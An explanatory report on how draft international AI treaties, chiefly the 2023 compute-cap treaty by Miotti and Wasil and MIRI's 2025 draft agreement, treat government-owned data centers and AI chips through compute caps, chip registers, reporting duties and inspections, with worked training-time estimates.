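# How draft international AI treaties treat government-owned data centers and chips

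## What a treaty can require of a government's own data centers

Draft international AI treaties are proposed agreements between states to limit or forbid the development of the most powerful AI systems. Researchers, campaigners and lawyers have been writing them since 2023. Many fear that someone will build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Many of the drafts rely on controlling hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and made by a handful of manufacturers, so states can count and inspect them far more easily than they can track software or ideas.

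Private companies run the best-known AI data centers, but governments also own AI chips, in national laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services. A treaty that limited only companies would leave governments free to continue AI development themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this might change as governments grasped the geopolitical stakes. It lists covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the main threats to the agreement. It therefore matters a great deal whether a treaty requires states to declare their own chips, by formally reporting to the other parties or to an international body what they hold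 and where.

### Chips and training time

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of machine learning, and a data center is a building that houses such chips together with their power supply, cooling and network. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps it takes, and they measure computing speed in FLOP per second. Treaty drafts use both measures, because a compute cap (a ban on training with more than a stated number of FLOP) limits the total number of operations, while a rule about chips limits how fast anyone can perform them.

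Chips differ in speed, so drafters need a common unit. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which they set at 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. In their draft, a "covered chip cluster" is any set of co-located or networked AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Their examples range from three eight-chip H100 servers in one building to "every supercomputer".

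A short formula connects the chips to the cap:

t = C / (N × r × u)

Here t is the training time in seconds, C is the total FLOP of the run, N is the number of chips, r is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilization, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice.

As an example, 16 H100s could run in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits and is faster than the 16-bit one. NVIDIA lists a peak of 3,958 trillion FLOP per second per chip for FP8 with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Without sparsity the peak is half that, as the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page notes, so r is about 1,979 trillion. At 50% utilization, the 16 chips together perform 16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5, or roughly 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

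The MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

By the same formula, a government site with 1,000 H100s at the same utilization would reach the prohibited total in less than 12 days, and one with 10,000 would reach it in about 28 hours. Large clusters often run less efficiently, but even at 30% utilization the 10,000 chips would need only two days. If another party learned of such a site a week late, the model would already be finished. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models over time unless someone lowered it or algorithmic progress stopped.

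### How a treaty reaches agencies and companies

Treaties bind states, and a ministry, an army or an intelligence service is part of the state, so if one of them breaks a treaty, the state has broken it. A company is not a party to the treaty, which affects it only through domestic law that its government passes and enforces. Scher and colleagues give two American precedents. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States required its firms to comply through a 1998 implementation act and Commerce Department regulations. After the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, Congress amended the Clean Air Act.

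Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above the thresholds and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. Jurisdiction here means the territory, people and bodies over which a state has legal authority. If the article contained only the second obligation, a government could argue that its own training runs were exempt because it grants permission and isn't one of the entities that need it. Drafts that tell states to "regulate developers" are open to the same argument.

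Government-owned compute is the easiest kind for a treaty to bind, although it is also the hardest to police under domestic law.

A company that hides chips risks being caught by regulators, tax authorities or the police. When an intelligence service hides chips, those authorities answer to the government that owns the chips, so only outsiders have a reason to look for them.

Older arms control treaties rarely had to distinguish government owners from private ones, because warships and warheads belong to states. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to the situation with AI, because private chemical firms had to comply with it as well as governments. States have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the convention.

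### Four duties

A draft can impose four separate duties on what a state holds, and arms control offers a precedent for each.

- A ban on certain uses. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A compute cap works the same way: the state keeps its chips but may not run certain jobs on them.
- A declaration. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave one another inventories of their capital ships. For chips, a declaration can be as coarse as a national total or as fine as a register, which lists items one by one and which the state updates on a schedule.
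- Inspection. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years.
- A limit on quantity. START I also held each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. The counterpart would be a ceiling on the H100-equivalents a government may own.

Drafters can combine these duties or leave some out. A government might accept a ban on large training runs by its intelligence services but refuse to disclose where their computers are. The other parties would then depend on national technical means (their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing). If a treaty requires declarations but not inspections, the parties have to trust what each state declares. If inspectors visit only declared sites, they can confirm what is on the list but will not find undeclared sites. A limit on quantity also requires a count, because otherwise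 the parties cannot tell whether a government has exceeded it.

### Four ways to word it

Drafts also differ in whether they explicitly mention government-owned data centers and chips. Some wording does, for instance by listing armed forces and intelligence services among the bodies whose chips a state must report. Other wording is general enough to cover them without mentioning them. Article V of the MIRI draft applies to "all covered chip clusters" within a party's jurisdiction and doesn't distinguish between owners, so on an ordinary reading it includes military clusters. Naming the armed forces would prevent a reluctant government from claiming that the article was meant only for commercial facilities.

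The opposite choice is a clause that expressly excludes defense or national security from the treaty. Such a clause would fit the European Union's traditional practice of governing military and civilian AI separately, which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes. The paper also reports a departure from that practice, a European Commission strategy of October 2025 that makes defense one of its flagship sectors and plans an infrastructure of highly secured computing capacity. A defense exclusion could exempt that kind of hardware from the treaty.

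The remaining texts do not address state holdings. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Government of the Netherlands published in November 2026, is typical of them, although it is a diplomatic statement and not a treaty. It contains no commitment to report a government's own chips. Developers of frontier models commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to build in ways of shutting them down. Policy makers recognize that legal frameworks need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, and they commit to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

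The founding text of a framework convention could also omit military data centers because the negotiators had postponed that dispute. This kind of treaty, which *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines, starts with loosely specified obligations and leaves later protocols to fill them in.

### Five test cases

Ownership, control and location are three ways to decide whether a data center counts as a state's own. They often give the same result, but in some of the five cases in the table they give different results.

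| Case | Who owns the chips | Who decides what runs on them | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's supercomputer | The state | The state | At home |
| A classified intelligence data center | The state | The state | At home, at a secret site |
| Commercial cloud capacity that a defense ministry rents | A company | The ministry, while it rents | At home or abroad |
| A private lab training a model under military contract | The lab or its cloud provider | The lab, to the military's specification | Usually at home |
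| A state-owned company's data center abroad | A company that the state owns | The company, perhaps on the state's instructions | In another country |

National laboratories are the easy case for a treaty to cover, and a draft that leaves them out covers no significant government-owned compute. The only complication is that a laboratory's computers may spend most of their time on physics or weather. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting computing capacity regardless of its purpose.

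The intelligence data center is the same as the laboratory on all three tests, so general wording that covers one covers both. But listing the intelligence data center's address may reveal a secret, whereas the laboratory's address is already public.

When a ministry rents cloud capacity, it controls computing that a company owns. If a treaty assigns the duty to declare by ownership, the duty falls on the cloud company through domestic law, and the resulting list shows a commercial building but not that a ministry trains models there. If the treaty assigns the duty by use, the ministry is responsible wherever the servers are. When the servers are in a third country, the host government can list the chips without knowing who the customer is.

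Whether a treaty covers a private lab working under a military contract depends on how its exclusion is worded. An exemption for "government facilities" would leave the lab under the rules for private developers, but an exemption for "military activities" would remove the same chips and staff from the treaty because the military is paying for the work. An exclusion by purpose can therefore exempt far more computing capacity than the state owns.

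When a state-owned company runs a data center abroad, "jurisdiction" may rest on the host country's territory or on the company's nationality, so both governments might declare the site, or each might leave it to the other. Wording tied to territory makes the host responsible, but it can leave a site uncovered. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, signatories would halt potentially unsafe training "within their borders" once AI came too close to loss of control. Read literally, that puts no duty to halt on the owner's government, and if the host has not signed, no government has that duty. The nonprofit argues that signatories would have an interest in preventing uncontrollable AI elsewhere too, but that interest would not oblige them to act.

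### Who writes the drafts, and their status

Most of the drafters are outside government. MIRI is a research institute, and the Existential Risk Observatory is a campaigning nonprofit. Scholars have also made proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews those published since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. International lawyers have designed institutions. For example, a post on Völkerrechtsblog builds on a Chinese proposal of July 2025 and describes a treaty-based organization with authority to monitor compliance.

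None of these drafts is in force. Scher and colleagues call theirs an illustrative example, treat its numbers as guesses and concede that the political will for it does not exist. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a binding treaty and had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no compute cap or chip register.

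Some governments called for international AI oversight in 2026, but none proposed a text of this kind. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published in September, asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Its signatories are leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. Days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards but said it was too late to call for a halt (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). The MIRI draft would make the United States and China the founding members of the council that runs the agreement, but neither is on the published list of the September call's signatories, and neither signed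 the Paris Declaration.

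## Self-reporting by states in the 2023 compute-cap treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence explicitly covers armed forces and requires governments to report where large numbers of AI chips are. Miotti and Wasil (2023) published it as a template of fourteen articles in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Miotti then worked at Conjecture, an AI company, and Wasil was an independent researcher. They borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a slightly earlier blueprint called TAISC. In *Taking control*, the policy paper that accompanies the treaty, Miotti and Wasil (2023) imagined most of the major AI powers signing within a year of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, but none did.

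### A ban that includes the military

Under Article II, each state "undertakes to prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. A separate paragraph bans AI at or above human level "for civilian or military purposes", regardless of how much computing went into it.

In Article II, states don't separately promise not to develop systems over the compute limit themselves, so a government could claim that the duty to "prohibit" applied only to everyone else. The word "military" makes that claim hard to defend, since a state can't prohibit military development while its own army carries it out. In the summary printed with the treaty, the parties "agree not to develop" such systems, which also supports the stricter reading.

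The text never mentions intelligence services, but "civilian or military" covers them, because some belong to the armed forces and others, such as the CIA, are civilian agencies.

The ban on possession and use would affect many agencies more than the ban on training would, because they run models that others trained. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, which is free to download, is over the threshold. A ministry that kept a copy on its own servers would hold a banned system even if it had never trained a model.

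Article I defines a FLOP as a single-precision (32-bit) operation, but developers now train mostly in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. Read literally, the cap would not count most of the arithmetic in a modern training run. The treaty has no rule for converting between formats, so a government could argue that a large run complied with the cap.

States must regulate work between 10^21 FLOP, the Danger Threshold, and 10^24 FLOP. "Any entity" working in this range has to show that it follows appropriate safeguards, such as outside audits and probabilistic risk assessments. The lower limit is one ten-thousandth of the EU AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* gives as 10^25 FLOP. A defense laboratory is surely an entity, but Article II doesn't specify whom it must satisfy, so the laboratory could arguably comply by submitting its documents to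 its own ministry.

### Which chips a state must report

Under Article V, each state must "self-report" to international authorities where there are "large concentrations" of advanced hardware and how much hardware they contain. Article I defines advanced hardware as powerful chips that "can be used to build" AI systems above the Danger Threshold. This definition depends only on what the chips can do, regardless of who owns them, who uses them or for what purpose, so a state can't leave a site off its report just because the army runs it.

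The definition also takes in a great many chips. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example (8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization), a single H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

10^21 / (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.01 million seconds, or just under 12 days

One chip can therefore reach the Danger Threshold in less than two weeks. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a good home computer might take between five weeks and four months, if it had enough memory. Almost any modern AI chip qualifies as advanced hardware, and only the words "large concentrations" distinguish a data center from a room of gaming PCs.

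The five test cases come out as follows.

| Case | Does the cap in Article II apply? | What would the Article V report show? |
|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's supercomputer | Yes | Its location and amount of hardware, if it counts as large |
| A classified intelligence data center | Yes | The same, including the secret address |
| Commercial cloud capacity that a defense ministry rents | Yes | The provider's building, but not the ministry's use of it |
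| A private lab training a model under military contract | Yes | The site where the chips are, but not the contract |
| A state-owned company's data center abroad | Probably, for both governments | Unclear which government must report it |

The treaty is strictest about intelligence data centers. Article V has no exception for national security and no separate procedure for classified sites. A government's report of amounts and locations needn't identify the owner, but this would conceal little in practice. Most commercial data centers are public knowledge, so foreign analysts could rule those out and examine the rest closely.

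Leaving out owners and users is more of a problem when a ministry rents computing power from a provider, because the state's report would show nothing unusual. A military training run in the provider's data center would still break the treaty if it exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but the report wouldn't help anyone find it.

Neither article contains a territorial limit that would exclude the company abroad. This strengthens the ban, because the owner's government can't easily argue that its company's foreign training runs are someone else's concern. But it makes the reporting duty unclear, since "self-report" might cover everything on a state's territory or everything the state controls. The first reading at least covers private chips at home. Under the second, the duty would fall mainly on government-owned compute, which is the reverse of the usual worry about such drafts.

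### Where the reporting duty is weak

The treaty gives no number for "large", whereas MIRI's later draft, which requires a register, sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Under Article V, a government could set its own threshold at 10,000 H100s and leave out a site with 5,000. On the assumptions above, those 5,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours. A government could also avoid reporting chips by spreading them over several linked buildings, since the text doesn't specify whether a concentration has to be in one place.

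The treaty also sets no deadline for a state's first report and no schedule for updates. It enters into force 60 days after any two states have ratified it, and the parties then meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the thresholds and the treaty's operation. A government could build a data center and finish several prohibited models between two meetings without missing a reporting deadline.

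The "relevant international authorities" that would receive the reports won't exist until the parties agree on an agency to verify compliance, which Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith. The parties also recognize the need for a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate within their borders, and they promise to negotiate one. They recognize that the self-reporting procedure must allow for the detection of "undeclared or secret facilities". This is the right aim, but a state's own report can't reveal facilities the state leaves out. Finding them takes chip sales records, satellites, informants or inspectors with a right to visit unlisted sites, and the treaty provides none of these directly.

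The treaty gives whistleblowers some protection, but it would do little for someone inside a secret state project. Article I defines a whistleblower as a person who reports dangerous development to the state where it is happening or to a "trusted international agency". For an engineer at a classified military site, the first option means reporting to the government that runs the site. The second becomes available only once the parties have created an agency. An engineer who warned another party's government would fall outside the definition and, it seems, outside the protection. Each state decides what protection is "appropriate", and the treaty doesn't override secrecy laws.

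Some of the other monitoring clauses are aimed at private developers. States must report to the UN Security Council when they suspect "an individual or group" of building highly dangerous AI, a phrase that doesn't naturally describe a defense ministry. The United States, China and the other three permanent members could veto any binding response by the Council. Another clause requires civilian developers to share evidence of dangerous work and of treaty violations, but military developers have no matching duty. The closest provision to a check on governments is each state's general promise to report suspected noncompliance, which doesn't specify who should receive the report or what happens next. If the parties disagree, they consult one another or use other peaceful means.

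A party may withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Miotti and Wasil took this formula from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months. Six months of warning is useful, especially if the other parties already have a list of the departing state's sites. But the compute-cap treaty doesn't limit how many chips a government may own, so a state could legally build up a huge stock, report it honestly, give notice and start training the day its withdrawal took effect. A state willing to cheat has no reason to give notice, since a large secret site would need only days to complete a prohibited training run.

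The September 2025 revision closed none of these gaps. Miotti and Wasil's fourteen articles are the same as in 2023, including the misprint "FLIP threshold" in Article XI and the two paragraphs numbered 3 in Article VIII. The thresholds are also unchanged, although according to the treaty, better algorithms will make dangerous AI possible with less computing.

### Why the owner should not matter

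The treaty doesn't explain why it pairs "civilian" with "military". Its preamble and the companion paper do contain the pieces of an argument:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI at or above human level. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil stress that no company has safeguards that provably remove dangerous capabilities.
2. The amount of computing used in training is a workable, if imperfect, sign of how close a system is to that level.
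3. An army that trains a model with the same methods on the same chips as a company faces the same control problem.
4. The harm would not stop with the owner. The preamble speaks of consequences for "all humankind", and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues for a global treaty on the same ground.
5. A cap that exempted governments would therefore leave the danger in place wherever governments trained models.

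Critics can use algorithmic progress to argue against the second premise, but this objection gives no reason to treat companies and governments differently, because if it is right, the cap fails for both.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Governments are better than companies at some kinds of protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A model in a military facility might therefore be harder to steal, but guards and clearances do much less about a model that its own operators can't control. A government could also protect private labs this way without running any large training itself.

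Government ownership can also be a reason for stricter rules. The preamble cites human misuse as well as uncontrolled AI as a source of risk, and a military cyber unit may intend to use a model in ways that a drug company doesn't. Rivals would also react more sharply to an army's program than to a company's. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across a wide range of tasks. A treaty that covered only private developers would permit such a program. These points support covering government-owned compute at least as strictly as private compute, even if it is too strong to claim that ownership makes no difference.

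### The exemption for MAGIC

The companion paper would allow only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), governed jointly by member states, to train models above its cap of 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out the design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If it couldn't prove safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The proposal calls for one of the most secure facilities on Earth, disconnected from the internet and perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore.

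This is hard to reconcile with the argument above. If an uncontrollable system is equally dangerous in the hands of OpenAI or the US military, it should be equally dangerous in the hands of an international consortium. Critics raised this objection soon after the treaty appeared. They argued that if the threshold is low enough to cross safely, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and it will be hard to refuse them. But if crossing it might be catastrophic, they argued, MAGIC shouldn't cross it either. They also thought a rule with no exceptions would be easier to defend in public than one that reserves the dangerous work for a more responsible group.

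The MAGIC papers predate this objection but offer a partial answer. Hausenloy and colleagues describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". On their account, MAGIC would be the world's only AGI project, so unlike a company or a national military program, it could take as long as it needed to check its work without risking falling behind a rival. Miotti and Wasil add that MAGIC would need compelling evidence of safety before it built powerful systems.

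That is a real difference, and no army could claim it. It makes the exemption depend on incentives and evidence, with ownership mattering only because it affects them. But Miotti and Wasil concede that experts don't yet know how to show that such a system is safe. Until they do, the exemption would have no practical effect, because MAGIC would have to stay under the cap. Once somebody claimed to have the evidence, the consortium would have a large say in judging it, even though it had set the threshold and wanted to go ahead. The objection is strongest here, though having a separate body review the evidence would partly answer it.

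The treaty text is stricter than the policy paper. It never mentions MAGIC, and Article VI gives the future agency a research role but doesn't exempt it from the cap. The agency may lift the Moratorium Threshold if it obtains compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. However, the treaty doesn't provide for lifting its separate ban on human-level AI, so the parties would have to amend Article II before anyone could lawfully build it.

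The treaty is, however, more useful than the MAGIC proposal for government-owned compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would have signatories order cloud providers to block training runs above the limit, and they expect this to need no new domestic monitoring because the providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. An army with its own data center has no cloud provider, so to cover it the proposal relies on states verifying one another's enforcement and on closer tracking of chips, for example through a "chip directory". Such a directory would complement Article V well, since the parties could compare the chips a country had bought with those it had declared.

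The proposal also cites the Manhattan Project as proof that a large program can keep its secrets. The US military hid the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Soviet spies still infiltrated it, which is a bad sign for MAGIC's security. The example is even more worrying for detecting hidden data centers, because a government that could conceal a project of that size could probably conceal some data centers.

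### TAISC and "A Narrow Path"

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), the 2023 blueprint by Tolga Bilge that Miotti and Wasil drew on, also reserves the largest permitted models for one international body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and that nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The second threshold answers part of the objection to MAGIC, because it applies even to the trusted developer, which couldn't argue for an exception. Both thresholds depend on the size of the training run, so on their face they would apply to a defense ministry as well as a company.

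A cap on runs doesn't by itself oblige a state to list its chips. The core components of *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter from the same year, include compute thresholds for "any given AI model", a shared safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance, but they also leave open what governments would have to report to the commission.

Bilge and Miotti later worked together on *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase plan from the campaign group ControlAI. In the first phase, countries adopt laws and policies meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase is building international institutions, and the third is working on AI that humans can control. *A Narrow Path* again proposes a single permitted developer, this time a joint project called GUARD, with a ban on competitors.

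The plan is more explicit than the 2023 treaty about governments as possible offenders. Its international institutions are meant to withstand "rogue development by state and non-state actors", while the treaty's clause on the Security Council mentions only individuals and groups. But the plan's three phases describe what institutions should achieve, not what a state must disclose about its own hardware. Article V of the treaty has gaps, but it does require a government to report how many chips there are and where they are.

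## The 2025 draft that registers every large chip cluster

Article V of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 requires each party to put all covered chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" into declared facilities and to list them in a register. The article doesn't mention armed forces or intelligence services, but its wording covers their chips because it makes no exception for a government's own clusters.

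### How the wording reaches governments

Under Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence and separately promises to prevent anyone else from developing it "within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV's ban on large training runs has the same two parts, so the draft avoids the gap that the word "prohibit" left in the 2023 treaty.

The draft applies to a cluster regardless of who owns it or what it is used for. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Article II defines "AI chips" as circuits designed primarily for AI, but the definition can extend to hardware that someone could repurpose for AI, and the examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". A national laboratory's supercomputer could therefore count even if it simulates physics and contains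 no chips designed primarily for AI.

Article II also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so an army that secretly exceeded them couldn't defend itself by saying it only wanted better translation software.

Scher and colleagues never argue at length for including governments, but the reason follows from the draft's main premise, that superintelligence threatens everyone wherever someone builds it. In his August 2025 talk on an earlier draft, Scher contrasted nuclear weapons, which governments own, with AI, which mostly comes from large companies. That may be why so much of the commentary is about getting companies to comply. In their notes on inspection, the drafters include military and intelligence data centers but would allow less intrusive checks there.

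### What a government must report before it trains

The agreement would create an agency called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the CTB's decisions.

Article IV uses three thresholds. To see how they would affect a government, suppose the site with 5,000 H100s that a state could have left out of its report under the 2023 treaty is a national laboratory's supercomputer. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, as before.

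| Threshold | What Article IV requires | Time for 5,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | A report and approval before training starts | 34 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training (further training of an existing model) above this amount | 5.6 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training above this amount | 56 hours |

Only AI training counts toward these totals, so the laboratory could run weather models for months without reporting them. The draft counts the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. This closes the 2023 treaty's loophole for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

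The 10^23 threshold mainly concerns models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had released the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could stop people from running them, but a treaty could stop large modifications. Under the 2025 draft, a ministry with a copy of DeepSeek-V3, a model the 2023 treaty would ban, could keep using it but could retrain it only slightly.

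A state must report training runs above 10^22 FLOP "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, in person at the facility, and either can refuse. They check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist that the CTB maintains. They may not take data or storage devices away, and the commentary lists classified data among the secrets that these rules should protect.

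An American weapons laboratory would need a Chinese official to sign off, on the laboratory's premises, on any training job that would take its whole machine more than about half an hour. The CTB may grant exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A defense ministry could request an exception, but the United States and China could each block the other's request.

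### A supercomputer enters the register

Appendix D of the paper describes how states would find the chips, and the laboratory's machine shows how the process would work.

Before the agreement takes effect, domestic authorities should already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, while foreign intelligence services form their own estimates. The laboratory's 5,000 chips draw 700 watts each, or 3.5 megawatts in total, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues rate satellite imagery as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips but only somewhat useful at 1,000, so it might miss the laboratory's cluster, although the laboratory's address is public.

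In the first ten days, the laboratory reports its machine to the domestic authorities, as every organization with a covered cluster must. By the tenth day, those authorities should be monitoring all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and checking the reports against manufacturers' sales records. International inspectors could test the sales records, but Appendix D suggests spot checks on limited samples.

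**Consolidation.** Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are if their operators accept monitoring equipment, and clusters below 1,000 have to move into larger facilities. Appendix D gives no rule for sizes in between, so the laboratory could probably keep its machine in place. A provision that parties "aim to avoid" housing AI chips with unrelated computer hardware might still cause trouble, since supercomputers often mix the two, though according to the commentary separation isn't strictly necessary. Inspectors must also be able to reach the site, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights.

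On **day 120**, the state submits its register to the CTB. The laboratory's entry lists the location, the type of chip, the quantity, the serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the interconnects (the links between the chips), which must be fast for the chips to train a large model together efficiently. The state must then submit an updated register at least every 90 days.

A quarterly list can't reveal a prohibited run that takes 56 hours. Inspectors can use the list to learn where to install their equipment and what they should find there, but the continuous monitoring under Article VII has to detect runs that short.

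**Upgrades and retirement.** The state must notify the CTB at least 14 days before moving any of the chips, even within the country, and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB has coordinated the certification of their destruction. A laboratory that shreds its own classified hardware would have to use an approved method, under oversight.

Under Article VI, monitors track new chips, including replacements, from the factory through packaging, assembly and sale until someone installs them in a declared cluster. Factories that monitors can't track must stop making AI chips. If an army ordered 5,000 chips for a secret site, the CTB would have a record of chips that left a factory and never appeared in a register. Article VI doesn't cap how many chips a government may own, but the Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

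The process could even increase government-owned compute, because Appendix D suggests that governments could buy chips from private owners and house them in monitored facilities.

A government that withdraws from the treaty would lose its registered clusters. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, either transfer its covered clusters, including its national laboratories' supercomputers, to control outside its territory that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The 2023 treaty had no such rule.

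### The 16-chip line

A government can keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents off the register. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly because a cluster that small would take impractically long to reach 10^24 FLOP, and partly to avoid affecting hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many, although MIRI notes that well-funded university labs have clusters of about that size. The limit of 25 gigabits per second has a similar purpose, since ordinary internet connections are slower.

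The threshold is a compromise with what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Scher set the threshold at eight H100-equivalents in his August talk, and the paper mentions eight as a possible later revision. MIRI admits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that even clusters of 16 probably can't be reliably monitored.

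A government could afford 63 separate clusters of 16 H100s, which would give it 1,008 chips without declaring any of them. If the chips trained together efficiently, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days. Article V prohibits networking such clusters, rotating them between sites, and splitting up larger ones to stay under the threshold, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing those rules on hardware that nobody has to declare. MIRI returned to the problem in April 2026 with a post on catching illicit distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over many sites.

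The paper also gives two different deadlines for small clusters. Article V requires every covered cluster to be registered within 120 days, but the schedule in Appendix D allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period makes sense for chips that belong to start-ups and universities, because the authorities have to find them first, but it makes little sense for a government's own chips. A ministry that wanted to cheat could claim that officials hadn't yet located a cluster of 100 H100s, which would need only 117 days to reach the prohibited total.

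### Renters, contractors and chips abroad

The register alone would treat the remaining test cases much as the 2023 treaty does, but the duty to report training runs adds information about who is using the chips.

| Case | Who registers the chips | What a run above 10^22 FLOP would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's supercomputer | Its government | The laboratory's code and data |
| A classified intelligence data center | Its government, including the address | The service's code and data |
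| Commercial cloud capacity that a defense ministry rents | The government of the country where the servers are | The ministry's use of the servers |
| A private lab training a model under military contract | The government of the country where the chips are | The lab's code and any military data it trains on |
| A state-owned company's data center abroad | The host, if it is a party, and perhaps the owner's government | The company's code and data, if either government reports the run |

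The draft improves most on its predecessor in its treatment of rented capacity. A defense ministry's training run counts as "conducted by the Party" wherever the servers are, so the ministry's government has to report it. If the servers are in a country outside the agreement, the ministry would also have to get American and Chinese inspectors into the building before it could lawfully start the run.

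Military contractors are also covered, since the draft makes no exemption based on the purpose of the work. Smaller jobs are harder to detect, because a ministry or contractor that stayed below 10^22 FLOP would not have to report them. An agency that only ran existing models would not have to report either.

The draft's weak point is chips held abroad. Article II defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction". Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond a country's borders, but under Appendix D each country is to find the clusters "within their borders". The commentary quotes better wording from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections on a state's territory or "in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that state. "Control" would clearly cover a government's data center on an overseas military base,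 and probably a state-owned company's foreign site. Article V omits the word, so the owner's government could say that the host country was responsible for registering the chips.

Once the agreement is in force, this gap narrows for chips that move between parties, because the sending and receiving states must both coordinate with the CTB. The gap remains for clusters that were already abroad.

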